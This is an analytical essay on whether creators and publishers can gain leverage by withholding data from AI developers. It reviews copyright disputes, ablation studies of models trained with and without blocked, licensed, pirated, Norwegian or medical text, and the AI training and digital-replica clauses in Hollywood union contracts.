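The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side. According to Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, it told the court that training was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers likely was not. It also argued that copying a page from a website should not by itself count as a "use" under copyright law, a more permissive position than the publishers want. Bonk (2026), in *The Wikimedia Foundation weighs in on the NYT's case against OpenAI*, reports the foundation's warning that an extreme ruling in either direction could threaten the open web.

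Anyone may copy Wikipedia, so its editors can't bargain by withholding articles. But the licence requires people who reuse an article to credit it and keep it under the same open terms, and Wikimedia wants chatbots to follow those rules when they fetch pages.

*AI Giants Share Wikipedia's Costs* describes partnerships in which Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity support Wikimedia financially in exchange for easier access to its data. These companies pay although the articles are free, which suggests that a host can earn money by selling convenient and reliable access without threatening to withhold anything.

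### Whether both criticisms can be true

OpenAI argues both that withholding does little and that it harms the public, but these claims are hard to reconcile. If refusals don't affect large developers, the harm must fall on people who can't afford substitutes. Yet much of the argument that withholding does little also applies to small developers. One newspaper's archive would rarely be a large share of a university's training data, so the university could usually do without it. The harm to the public must therefore come mainly from many refusals together, and those could also hurt OpenAI.

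Much depends on what the large developer does when many sources refuse:

| Large developer's response | What those who refuse get | What happens to a small lab |
|---|---|---|
| Uses copies it already has | Nothing | Goes without, unless it also has copies |
| Buys or generates other data | Nothing | Goes without if it can't afford the substitute |
| Pays those who refused | Money or better terms | Goes without, unless the licence has a cheap or free tier |
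| Goes without | Leverage for as long as they can hold out | Also goes without |

Both criticisms hold fully only in the first two rows. If the developer pays for the data, the sceptics are wrong because the refusal has worked, though open-web advocates may still be right about the harm to small labs. If the developer goes without the data, the refusal has at least put it at some disadvantage.

### How advocates of bargaining reply

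Advocates of bargaining agree with the sceptics that most individuals have almost no leverage, which is why they want people to organise and why Vincent now favours scarce data.

They can also argue that high negotiating costs are a reason for owners to license their work collectively. If finding and dealing with the owner of one book costs $500, licensing 200,000 books would cost $100 million before the authors got anything. If one body represented all the owners and the negotiation cost $1 million, that would be $5 a book. The economists writing for the Copyright Office note that music already works in roughly this way, with organisations that sell blanket licences and divide the money among their members. However, they doubt that such bodies could represent everyone whose work is on the web.

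Advocates see existing licences as proof that developers will pay. Hendrix reports that the Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency, a Hollywood talent agency, argued in their brief that AI training licences are workable, and that the actor Cate Blanchett and the director Steven Soderbergh joined them. But Sag contends that licences that grant access or avoid litigation do not establish a broader market. A publisher may not mind which of these it is paid for, but the difference is crucial for writers whose work is already public, since they have no access left to sell.

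Advocates mainly answer the worry about a closing web by arguing that unpaid copying is itself causing websites to close. Copyhype's *Will Fair Use Undermine the Open Web* (2026) cites Wikimedia's estimate that bots associated with AI training account for nearly a third of its most bandwidth-intensive traffic. Human page views of the English Wikipedia also fell by 8 per cent in a year, and Copyhype blames AI summaries for drawing visitors away. The economists writing for the Copyright Office think a licensing requirement may be the only workable way to remove website owners' incentive to shut out the public, although they expect it to have costs.

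Digital Content Next, a trade group for online publishers, argues that unpaid use takes away the incentive to create original work. The evidence for this is mixed. OpenAI's economic expert compared sales of more than 100 books by authors suing OpenAI, who include John Grisham and George R.R. Martin, with sales of books that OpenAI had not trained on, and found no significant difference. But OpenAI says that demand for such books depends on the writer's reputation, so the result may not hold for a freelance journalist or a writer of product guides.

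Withholding can also be selective. A hospital could charge a large company for its data and give university researchers free access, much as conscious data contribution favours a smaller rival. Selective withholding is easier with a private archive than on the open web, where a company can copy whatever a newspaper makes public for researchers.

Not all opponents of concentrated power agree with EFF. The economist Joseph Stiglitz and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, backed the publishers and authors in the New York case, according to Hendrix. They fear that free training data will make the largest developers even stronger, while EFF's side fears that licence fees will keep small developers out.

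Advocates of bargaining, sceptics and open-web advocates disagree about several questions that evidence could help to settle:

- How much worse does a model get without a whole group's data, and how much of the loss can other data make up?
- Do developers sign licences because they need the data for training, or because they want easier access and fewer lawsuits?
- What does it cost to license a work through a shared body, and how much useful text could such bodies cover?
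- When websites block AI crawlers, how often do researchers, libraries and readers lose access too?
- Does unpaid AI use lead people to publish less, or to put more behind paywalls?
- Would licence fees shut out small developers, even with cheap or free terms for them?
- How much would foreign developers gain if American ones had to pay?

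## How much models lose without the withheld data

The most direct way to measure what withheld data is worth to a developer is to train two otherwise identical models, one with the data and one without it. Researchers call this an ablation. If the two models do equally well, withholding the data would not have made the developer's model worse, at least on the tests used.

An ablation usually measures how a model would perform if its developer had never had the data, but many real refusals come after the developer has copied it. Vincent and colleagues suggested that earlier simulations of data strikes could help predict how well a strike would work, but noted that much would depend on whether regulators could make companies regularly retrain or delete their models. Without such a requirement, a developer would probably lose less at first than an ablation suggests.

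### Websites that block AI crawlers

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how much a model loses when its developers respect robots.txt blocks. They started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages taken from Common Crawl, and removed every page from sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. This cut the text by 8 per cent. They then trained one model on the full collection and another on the remaining text, using 100 billion tokens for each. Both models had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which is very small by commercial standards.

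On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on all the text averaged 42.5 per cent and the model trained without the blocked sites averaged 42.8 per cent. Fan and colleagues then also removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers, about 4 per cent of the remaining text, and trained a third model, which averaged 42.6 per cent.

These results favour the sceptics, but the tests had little room to show a loss. The model trained on all the text got 20.8 per cent on a commonsense test with five choices per question, where guessing would get 20. It got 32.0 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam with four choices, where guessing would get 25. Chance also affected the averages. On one two-choice test, the model trained without the blocked sites did 5.3 points better, for no obvious reason. Without that test, its average is about 0.3 points below the full model's instead of slightly above.

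Models trained without the withheld data did worse on factual questions drawn from tables and lists, and on those containing false statements designed to mislead. Fan and colleagues think medical and scientific sites supply many of the tables, and that newspapers may help a model resist false claims.

To test specialist fields, the researchers took the model trained without blocked sites and added back one kind of site for the last stretch of training. Medical sites, such as WebMD and the JAMA Network, made the clearest difference. After 1.7 trillion tokens in total, the score on questions about biomedical research rose from 61.4 to 63.0 per cent, and the score on health and science claims rose from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding back news sites or maths and science sites did not consistently improve scores on their own subjects.

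The medical gain is small and partly uncertain. Adding maths and science sites raised the score on the health and science claims by 1.1 points, so differences of about a point may mean little. Medicine may also stand out partly because the medical sites supplied around 10 billion tokens, compared with about 1 billion from the news sites.

Removing the news publishers probably had so little effect because much of their work also appears on other sites. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that shared a run of 50 tokens with a New York Times page. Filtering out the blocked sites, including the Times itself, only reduced the share of such documents from 0.354 to 0.267 per cent, because blogs and other websites had republished or quoted the articles. A newspaper can't easily block crawlers from those sites.

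### Openly licensed text

A stricter test is to train only on text that anyone may reuse. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books, wikis and computer code. They trained two models with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion, and compared them with models of the same size given the same amount of training on unlicensed text. The model trained on 1 trillion tokens outperformed the comparable models on over half the tests. It was especially good at coding and academic knowledge but did worse on two tests of everyday common sense.

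In a more controlled comparison, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on different collections, using 28 billion tokens each time. FineWeb, a filtered collection of ordinary web pages, did best on most tests. The openly licensed text did best on MMLU and a science test but was significantly worse on common sense. Other researchers have found that performance on one of the common-sense tests depends heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports, which the open collection has little of. If so, a developer restricted to open text might lose more from lacking hobby blogs than from lacking academic publishers' work.

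This shows that open text can replace unlicensed text at the scale of 2023 and 2024 models, but it may run out at larger scales. To reach 2 trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a slightly larger model trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat their model on most tests. They warn that this isn't a fair comparison because the training budgets were so different. Still, a developer would struggle to find 36 trillion tokens of openly licensed text.

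*Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes TinyComma, a model with 1.8 billion parameters trained only on the Common Pile. It did better than other open models of its size but worse than the larger Common Pile models and the models trained on unlicensed text.

Open material seems to substitute better for withheld data in post-training, where developers need much less of it. *Multi-SFT* (2026) describes 502,818 pairs of instructions and responses in five European languages, all from permissively licensed data and models. Nine models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters did better in languages other than English after fine-tuning on these pairs than after fine-tuning on the original English collections, which included text from closed commercial models. They did about as well in English. However, the new collection also covered more languages, which could explain much of the gain. All nine models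 had already been pretrained, so the result doesn't show that a developer could do without unlicensed text.

*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports a comparison, planned in advance, between a model fine-tuned on all 2,657 available articles and one fine-tuned on only the 1,431 with permissive licences. The second model was 1.2 percentage points less accurate, with a range of 0.3 to 2.1. Its training set left out almost half the articles, so the loss may come from having fewer examples rather than from lacking the restricted ones in particular.

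### Pirated books

Outsiders can test whether a commercial model completes passages more accurately when they come from books that were probably in its training data, though they can't retrain the model without a given book. Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, did this with Books3, a collection of roughly 195,000 pirated books that a programmer assembled for training language models. They tested 12,916 books, 6,349 of them in Books3. For each book, they took up to 100 short passages, hid a name in each and asked the model to fill it in.

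Comparing books in Books3 with other books could mislead if models would have learned a lot about the Books3 titles anyway. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used publication year, because Books3 has far more books from some years than others, especially 2012 to 2020. They argue that, after allowing for popularity, a book's publication year should affect how much a model has learned about it only through whether the book is in Books3. This assumption may not quite hold, because people have probably discussed recent books more online.

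A book's inclusion in Books3 raised accuracy by an estimated 23 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 21 per cent for GPT-4o. For Claude, Gemini and a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters, the increase was 7 to 9 per cent. These are relative gains on low scores, and for GPT-3.5 the gain amounted to about three more correct names in every hundred. The effect was larger for less popular books, which have fewer reviews and summaries for models to learn from.

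The true effect could be larger for GPT-3.5. Jia and Nagaraj got the full text of all their books from Library Genesis, the pirate library that OpenAI also used for GPT-3.5, so some of the books in their comparison group may have been in the model's training data too.

Jia and Nagaraj conclude that their results refute the claim that any single source has a negligible effect on a model. Matthew Sag disagrees, arguing in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* that testing whether a model can fill in hidden names measures memorisation and gives almost no evidence of whether it is better at summarising, translating or following instructions. He seems right about general ability. But a publisher whose books contain information that is hard to find elsewhere may care more about whether the model knows that information than whether it translates better. The test is relevant to that publisher, even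 if it doesn't show that users would pay for the knowledge.

Meta tested how books affect general ability by replacing part of Llama's training data with books from Library Genesis, according to *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* (2025), a Business Insider article about documents from a copyright lawsuit. Adding science, technology and fiction books improved Llama's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by 4.5 per cent, and adding fiction alone improved it by 6 per cent. Scores on a test of social common sense rose by as much as 5.5 per cent.

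Vincent is probably right that the tests show Meta can put a value on particular data, and that developers have a reason to keep such results private. One Meta engineer mentioned doing more than 100 ablations for Llama 4 and earlier models, and Meta doesn't publish the results. Vincent told Business Insider that a model could be sure of the answer to one BoolQ question, about whether elves and humans can have children in *The Lord of the Rings*, only if Tolkien's books were in its training data. This seems too strong, since fans have written about the question at length.

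People describe the gains as large or small depending on their interests. Bill Gross, whose company ProRata wants AI developers to pay creators, said that 5 per cent was "actually a lot" because each extra point is so hard to get. The authors suing Meta wanted to show that it had no need to pirate books. In *Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), their lawyers pointed out that Meta had also built models without Library Genesis, and said the pirated books had only made its models "marginally better" than some competitors'. Authors who want payment for their books have reason to describe the same gain as large.

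### Newspapers in a smaller language

Fan and colleagues found that English-language news was easy to replace, but news in other languages may not be. In 2023, Norwegian publishers asked their government for compensation if developers used their work, and the Ministry of Culture and Equality told the National Library to find out what that work was worth. In the resulting study, *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained 17 models with 7 billion parameters each and tested them on 28 tasks.

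Researchers trained one model on 40 billion words of text that excluded the publishers' books and newspapers, and another on 82 billion words that included them, using the same number of training steps. The second model scored 6.7 per cent higher on average. Further training on the publishers' newspapers alone improved the first model by 6.4 per cent, and on their non-fiction books by 3.2 per cent, while training on their fiction made it 1.4 per cent worse.

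These later figures partly reflect extra training, since the researchers compared the models with one that had stopped training earlier. But extra training on fiction did not help, so the kind of text also mattered. Meta had found that fiction did help, though with different tests and in English. The Norwegian tests may also have missed some benefits of novels, since the model trained on extra fiction wrote more varied text.

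The benefit almost disappeared when the researchers started from Mistral 7B, a model trained mostly on English. They suggest either that Mistral had already been trained on enough text for more to matter less, or that its undisclosed training data included similar material. Training the models to follow instructions with nearly 5,000 examples from research assistants also narrowed the gap. A developer training a Norwegian model from scratch would therefore gain much more from the newspapers than one adapting an English model.

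After seeing the results, some right holders demanded that the agreements covering their text be reinterpreted, and the researchers could not release the original models. The researchers then removed about 1 billion words from the newspapers that withdrew and trained replacements. These performed about as well as the originals, although Norwegian newspapers as a group were valuable training data.

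Smaller languages have even less text to spare. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tested models in 30 languages and found that their ability in a language largely tracks how much text in that language is on the web. Matching English in the smallest languages would take material beyond the usual web collections, which could put a national library or a newspaper archive in a better bargaining position than a much larger English publisher. Blocks also seem to have removed the most text in English, where models can best do without it. When the developers of *Apertus* (2025), an open multilingual model, removed sites that now block AI crawlers from every copy of the web they used, going back to 2013, they lost more text in English than in other languages.

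### A whole field

No one has trained a large model without one profession's work, but Rathi and Radford (2026) came close for medicine in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They were testing whether developers could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. Their models were too small to learn much about weapons, so they used medicine as a stand-in. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, removing either whole medical documents or just the medical words and passages within documents.

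Both methods brought the largest models down to about the level of guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, without noticeably hurting their performance in biology, other sciences or the humanities. When the researchers removed individual words and passages, the model's answers to common health questions were ten times less likely to be correct.

Rathi and Radford also estimated the loss in terms of computing power. Their largest model trained without medical words and passages predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on everything with less than one 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents weakened the model much less, to the level of one trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power, because the remaining documents still contained scattered medical facts.

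A strike by doctors would be more like removing whole documents. Doctors could withhold their articles and websites, but they couldn't delete a sentence about insulin from a novel or a patient's blog. They also write only some of the medical text on the web, whereas Rathi and Radford removed medical text regardless of who wrote it. Their results are therefore closer to the maximum effect of a strike than to its likely effect.

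Fan and colleagues restored only a few large medical sites and saw gains of about two points. If medicine as a whole matters much more than its leading sites, most of the value must lie in text that many sources share. A group would therefore need to cover a large part of a field before its refusal had much effect, as in the ten-publisher example, where the last refusals hurt the developer most.

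### Why the average can hide a large loss

The experiments agree more than they seem to, because they measure different things:

| Text left out | Model size (parameters) | Effect on general tests | Where the loss was clearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that block AI crawlers | 1.5 billion | Almost none | Medical questions, by about 2 points |
| Everything without an open licence | 1.7 billion and 7 billion | Mixed | Everyday common sense |
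| Norwegian publishers' books and newspapers | 7 billion | Scores were 6.7 per cent higher with them | Models trained from scratch |
| All medical text | Up to 1.8 billion | None noticeable outside medicine | Medical exams, down to guessing |

The overall score on a general exam gives little weight to any one field. Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions, 40 of them about medicine. A model that fell from 70 to 25 per cent on the medical questions would get 18 fewer answers right, lowering its overall score by only 1.8 points. If 5 questions depended on one newspaper's exclusive reporting and the model got all of them wrong, it would lose half a point. Fan and colleagues saw a difference ten times that size on one test, apparently by chance.

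The loss also depends on how many other sources contain the same information. Models learn grammar, reasoning and well-known facts from millions of documents, so losing a few sources makes little difference. They may learn a rare drug interaction, the plot of an obscure novel or the findings of a local investigation from only one or two documents. Jia and Nagaraj's result for less popular books fits this explanation.

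The evidence for individual news outlets is weaker. Fan and colleagues used the AI model DeepSeek-R1 to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about events in New York Times articles. The model trained on all the text got 28.9 per cent right and the model trained without blocked sites got 27.5 per cent, while guessing would get 25 per cent. The 14-question difference, which they describe as a loss of specific knowledge, could easily be chance, and putting news sites back at the end of a longer training run didn't improve the score. Their models were probably too small to have learned much from the Times.

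### What a model can look up

During training, a model may see an article once among billions of documents, and it may learn little from a fact that appears in only one of them. In retrieval, the model has the article's text as it answers, so a single copy is enough for it to use the fact.

Fan and colleagues measured this loss while checking their Times questions. DeepSeek-R1 answered 99.0 per cent correctly with the relevant article and 91.7 per cent without it. OpenAI's GPT-4o, also without the article, answered 89.8 per cent correctly. So a large model could answer most of the questions from what it already knew, or work out the likely answer from the choices, but having the article cut DeepSeek-R1's errors from 83 to 10. DeepSeek-R1 had also written the questions, which may have made them easier for it.

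The gap would probably be wider for today's news, which no model can have learned in training. A newspaper that blocks only training crawlers therefore still allows the more valuable use of its articles.

Retrieval can also reduce the loss from missing training data. A model trained on few medical papers will do better if it can open such papers when it needs to.

### Whether small experiments apply to the largest models

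Researchers can afford to train only models far smaller than the ones people use. GPT-6 Astra was trained on at least ten trillion tokens, over a hundred times as many as Fan and colleagues used for their main comparison. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have been too small to memorise much, and that they couldn't test the kind of reasoning needed in maths and science.

There is some evidence that larger models lose more when specific data is missing, because they would have learned more from it. Jia and Nagaraj found no effect of Books3 on a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, but a gain of about 9 per cent for the version with 70 billion. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between models with and without medical text widened as they added computing power. When Fan and colleagues tested existing models on the Times questions, one with half a billion parameters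 scored 24.4 per cent and a related one with 7 billion scored 36.4 per cent.

Developers of the largest models can make up for missing text with synthetic data, expert graders, automatically marked tasks and licensed articles. The Norwegian results suggest that even a few thousand instructions can partly compensate for a gap in pretraining.

Synthetic data may not be an independent substitute, though, because it comes from a model that has already learned from people's work, often including work that the people who made it now want to withhold. *Multi-SFT* warns that many datasets with permissive licences contain text generated by models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. Kandpal and colleagues left such text out of the Common Pile because its legal status is unclear. If a developer uses an old model to write textbooks for a new one, some of what the old model learned from withheld books may pass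 to the new one. Refusals would then have less effect on companies that already have a good model. Newcomers would benefit less from synthetic data, because OpenAI and Google forbid others to use their models' output to train competing models.

It is hard to know how these effects balance. A single refusal probably still has almost no effect on the general ability of the largest models, because they have even more alternative data. The loss of specific knowledge may be larger than the small experiments suggest, but a developer can recover some of it through retrieval if the documents are available. The effect on demanding work, such as a day-long software project or a difficult diagnosis, is largely unknown, because published ablations mostly use short questions with a single right answer.

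### An experiment that would settle more of it

A better experiment would remove one profession's output from the training data of a series of models, and increase their size until the trend was clear. For doctors, it could compare four versions of the same training set:

| Version | Text removed | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | The starting point |
| Strike | Everything on sites that doctors and their publishers control | The effect of a refusal that doctors could actually carry out |
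| Strike with copies removed | The same, plus copies and close paraphrases elsewhere | How much republishing weakens the refusal |
| No medicine | All medical text, whoever wrote it | The greatest possible loss |

Researchers should replace whatever data they remove with the same amount of other text. Otherwise they can't tell whether a model got worse because it lacked doctors' work or because it was trained on less text. Several existing studies have this problem. Researchers should also train each version more than once, because random variation was as large as many of the gaps Fan and colleagues tried to measure.

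Every version would then need the post-training that commercial models get, once with doctors grading the answers and once with only synthetic examples and automatic grading. The synthetic examples would have to come from a model that had not learned from the withheld text. If the gap closed without doctors, a refusal would have little lasting effect. If it closed only with their help, doctors would have more power by withholding that help than by withholding their published articles.

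Finally, they should test the models on general exams, medical questions and cases newer than the training data, with and without the ability to look things up. The largest models should have at least 70 billion parameters, because Jia and Nagaraj found an effect at that size that they couldn't detect at 8 billion.

Such a project would be expensive. The Norwegian researchers used 270,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to train their 17 models of 7 billion parameters each. Large developers could afford it and already have most of the data, but they would have good reason not to publish a result that helped doctors or publishers set a price for their data. The Norwegian researchers could publish their results because a government asked for the study, a public library held the texts, and the right holders allowed their use.

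## Whether those who do the work control the data: screenwriters and actors

The training experiments suggest that a group has to withhold a large part of a field's material before a developer loses much. Hollywood's screenwriters and actors are poorly placed to do this, because the studios usually own the scripts and the footage. The major studios hire them under union contracts, and both the Writers Guild and the actors' union have struck for months at a time, but the unions mostly withhold labour, or members' consent to the use of their faces and voices.

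### Who holds the scripts and the footage

US copyright law generally treats an employer as the author of what its employees create for their jobs, and a screenwriter who sells a finished script normally signs over the copyright. Similarly, SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI*, written for members after the 2023 strike, tells actors that the employer "legally owns all materials created from your work on a motion picture". A developer that wants a studio's scripts or films therefore asks the studio, and the people who made them have no general right to stop the sale.

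A strike doesn't change this. It stops new scripts and performances, but the studio keeps its library and could license it during the strike. A strike also puts pressure on the studios rather than on AI developers, which have no contract with either union. The actors' union said a ban on AI might backfire partly because the union can't control companies it doesn't bargain with.

Writers and actors do control some data before a studio has it. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advises Writers Guild members to refuse AI transcription in pitch meetings, because the transcript would amount to free written material. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the actors' 2026 contract lets producers use audition recordings only for casting, which seems to rule out training on them. Actors who don't get a part may therefore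 have more say over training on their audition tapes than the star has over training on the finished film.

### What the 2023 strikes won on training

The writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and the actors for 118. Both bargained with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios and streaming services.

*Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) reports that writers were worried a studio would generate a first draft with AI and then hire a writer to revise it, which pays much less than writing the original. Under their contract, a writer who receives an unpublished AI-generated screenplay counts as its first writer for both pay and credit, and the studio has to disclose that AI produced it.

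The writers got much less on training. Their contract reserves the guild's right to argue that the contract or other law prohibits using writers' material to train AI. This mainly makes it harder for a studio to claim later that the guild gave up that argument by signing. It doesn't stop a studio from licensing a script for training.

Many actors had wanted a ban on AI training, but SAG-AFTRA told them that "an outright ban was not something that we could achieve". It pointed out that none of the Hollywood unions had won a ban or a requirement of express consent, and that the courts were still deciding what the law allowed. The actors' union said it had kept the same right to object as the writers, although its contract doesn't mention that right. US labour law also requires employers to bargain only over wages, hours and working conditions, and the union thought it unclear whether some uses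 of AI would fall under those subjects.

Because the studios own the copyrights, the Writers Guild wrote in December 2024 to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Sony, asking them to stop AI companies from taking writers' work. The guild's magazine, Written By, urged the studios to "come off the sidelines". Six months later Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney, but over pictures of their characters, not scripts. In October 2026 the writers', actors', directors' and musicians' unions filed a joint brief supporting The New York Times against OpenAI. The brief says that developers trained on their members' scripts, programmes and music without consent, but the unions are not parties to the case.

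### The 2026 training clause

In 2026 the studios accepted a clause about AI training. The writers' version, in the memorandum of agreement published by WGA (2026), requires a company to notify the guild in writing if it licenses writers' material for AI training. This applies only if the licence goes to a "non-affiliated third party", the company is paid for it, and it is for training a "public-facing commercially available" system to create new outputs. If the guild asks, the company must then meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any", under a confidentiality agreement.

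The guild cannot refuse the licence, and the clause doesn't require a company to pay writers anything. It sets no deadline for the notice, so a company could apparently sign first and tell the guild afterwards. The actors' clause, as the Association of Talent Agents summarises it, has almost the same conditions and applies to performances in picture or sound.

Much of what a studio might do with its library falls outside both clauses on a plain reading:

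| What happens to the scripts or performances | Must the studio tell the union? |
|---|---|
| The studio sells them to an unrelated company that trains a public chatbot or video generator | Yes |
| The studio trains its own model | No, because it grants no licence |
| The studio licenses them to a company in the same group | No, because the buyer is affiliated |
| An outside company uses them to train a private model for the studio | No, because the model isn't public |
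| The studio lets an outside developer train on them without payment | No, because the studio receives no compensation |
| A developer copies them from the web or a pirate library | No, because the studio grants no licence |
| A developer pays to let its system look them up, without training on them | No, because the clauses cover only training |

Some of these gaps are large. Amazon owns a film studio and develops AI models, and this clause would not require it to tell the guild if it trained those models on the studio's scripts. In September 2024, Lionsgate gave the AI company Runway access to its film and television library to train a model for Lionsgate's own use. Because of the gap for private models, an identical deal signed today would apparently need no notice, unless Runway also used the films to improve its public products. The library reportedly proved too small to build a useful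 model by itself, which suggests that even a studio may not have much to withhold.

It is also unclear whether the notice rule covers finished films. WGA says in its plain-language summary of the contract that the rule covers both scripts and "the produced projects based on those scripts". But the clause mentions only "literary material", and WGA notes in the summary that the contract's wording prevails if the two differ. A studio that licensed a film without its script might therefore argue that it did not have to notify the writers, though it would have to notify the actors.

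The clause may still be useful, because a union that knows who is buying and at what price can work out what its members' work is worth to a developer, which outsiders usually can't. The guild also keeps its legal right to demand information it needs to enforce the contract, and the companies must now meet with it at least twice a year, if it asks, to discuss their use of AI. But confidentiality could stop the guild from telling its own members the price. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* seems right to conclude that licensing scripts for training would be only "slightly more onerous" for studios.

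The directors accepted similar terms in June 2026. Studios must notify the Directors Guild if they license a director's work to train a generative system, according to the Miami Herald's *DGA's board backs tentative contract with major studios*. They must also meet with the guild to bargain over any pay its members may be due, according to *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract*. The directors' 2023 agreement did not mention training.

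Directors gained more control over how studios use AI on the productions they direct. They have authority over any AI-generated footage, a rule that the DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026) sums up as "footage is footage". DGA (2026) also reports a renewed commitment that directors' work must be done by a person, and a new employer-funded training programme for members. Directors can therefore keep their role when a studio replaces a camera crew with a video generator, but they can't stop the studio from selling their old films to the generator's developer.

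### Why the unions didn't get more in 2026

None of the three unions struck in 2026. Dalton (2026) wrote in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that a walkout "never seemed to be in the cards" during the actors' talks. Writers approved their contract by 90.4 per cent and actors approved theirs by 91.4 per cent, though only 19.3 per cent of eligible actors voted.

The writers also urgently needed money for their health fund, which was running short because there were fewer jobs and medical costs were rising. WGA expects the new contract to bring the fund at least $321 million in additional contributions over four years. Studios will concede only so much to avoid a strike, so a union that asks for more health insurance money may have to accept less control over AI training. Writers who needed medical cover had good reason to put it first.

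According to RedShark News, the top priority of the AMPTP, which represents the studios, was a longer period without strikes like those of 2023, and all three unions agreed to four-year contracts instead of the usual three. The actors' agreement runs until 30 June 2030, and RedShark News points out that their union can't strike over AI before then. That is a long time to give up the threat of a strike when the technology is changing so quickly.

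### Consent to digital replicas

Actors have much stronger rights over replicas of themselves than over AI training. Since 2023, a producer who wants to scan a performer must get the performer's consent and give 48 hours' notice, or notice at hiring if that is later. The producer must also describe each intended use in reasonably specific terms and get new consent for a different project. Actors are generally paid when a producer uses the replica.

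A licence that Disney agreed with OpenAI in December 2025 shows the difference between the two kinds of right. It would have let users of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, make clips with more than 200 Disney characters, but it excluded actors' faces and voices. Disney could license a character it owned without asking the people who had played or voiced it, as long as their likenesses were left out. The deal fell through after OpenAI decided in March 2026 to close Sora.

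In practice, consent protects actors less when they have little bargaining power. When asked whether a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't be scanned, SAG-AFTRA answered, "The short answer is yes." A star can probably refuse and keep the part, but a background actor may lose the day's work to somebody who agrees. The contract's minimum terms matter most to background actors because they apply to everybody the producer could hire instead.

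The 2026 agreement closed several gaps in these rules. Producers can now make a convincing replica from ordinary film footage, without a scan, and the agreement makes clear that such a replica carries the same protections as a scanned one. Producers must now pay at least the day performer's rate to use a replica that an actor had made independently. From July 2027, new productions will need consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language, which the 2023 contract allowed without consent. Producers must also have a business reason for requesting a scan, though they don't have to volunteer it.

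The most important change for bargaining is a limit on using digital replicas during strikes. A studio with replicas of its cast could in principle keep filming while the actors were on strike, using their own data to weaken their bargaining position. Under the 2023 terms, a producer could continue any specific use that an actor had agreed to before the strike began. Producers now may not use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could have refused to work. The ban seems to leave out changes that never needed consent, such as small alterations that stay within the script, but it protects the actors' ability to withhold labour by limiting what the studio can do with the data it already has.

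### The rejected fee on synthetics

A synthetic performer doesn't copy a recognisable actor, so nobody can refuse consent. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" whose publicity alarmed many performers. Since 2023, producers have had to notify the actors' union and bargain with it over synthetic performers.

Before the 2026 talks, people in the industry expected SAG-AFTRA to ask for a fee nicknamed the "Tilly tax". A production that used a synthetic performer would pay a compensation fund what it would have paid a union member for the role. Two studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*) that the AMPTP would not consider the fee because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. Studios have long been reluctant to accept terms for technology before they know how they will use it.

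The union instead got a test for the use of synthetic performers. Producers agreed that they do not intend to use one in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must also show that it adds significant value compared with a digital replica of a real actor. If a stunt is too dangerous for a person, for example, the union can ask why a replica of a consenting, paid stunt performer wouldn't do. If they can't agree, the union can go to arbitration, where damages may be higher than a human performer's pay. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month.

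The agreement doesn't define "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland argues that this uncertainty "is itself a deterrent", which may be true, depending on how arbitrators rule. If a human would earn $100,000 for a role, the proposed fee would have guaranteed an added cost of $100,000, so the producer would save nothing on pay. Without the fee, a producer who expects a one-in-four chance of losing the arbitration faces the same average cost only if damages would be $400,000. If the likely damages were $150,000, the average cost would be $37,500, plus any cost of a month's delay. A studio that doubts the union will bring a case would be deterred even less.

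Advertisers accepted a fee that the film studios rejected. Under the actors' contract for commercials, a producer who uses a synthetic performer alongside at least one human principal performer must pay 1.5 times the session fee, plus pension and health contributions (DLA Piper, 2025). A human would also earn further fees as the advertisement continued to run. For a synthetic performer, those further fees seem to count only towards the size of the contributions, so a synthetic performer could still be cheaper in a long campaign.

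### When performers withheld the recording itself

Some performers have refused, or threatened to refuse, to let producers record the data in the first place. This comes closer to withholding data than most of what happened in Hollywood.

In December 2025, the British actors' union, Equity, asked members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set, and 99 per cent of those who voted said yes. The vote was indicative and, as Screen Daily explained, gave members no legal cover for industrial action, which would have required a second, statutory ballot. Pact, the producers' association, told iAfrica that most productions don't scan performers and that those that do generally use the scans for editing or special effects. If so, a refusal would have inconvenienced only a few expensive productions. Pact also said it had already offered AI terms in line with those in other countries.

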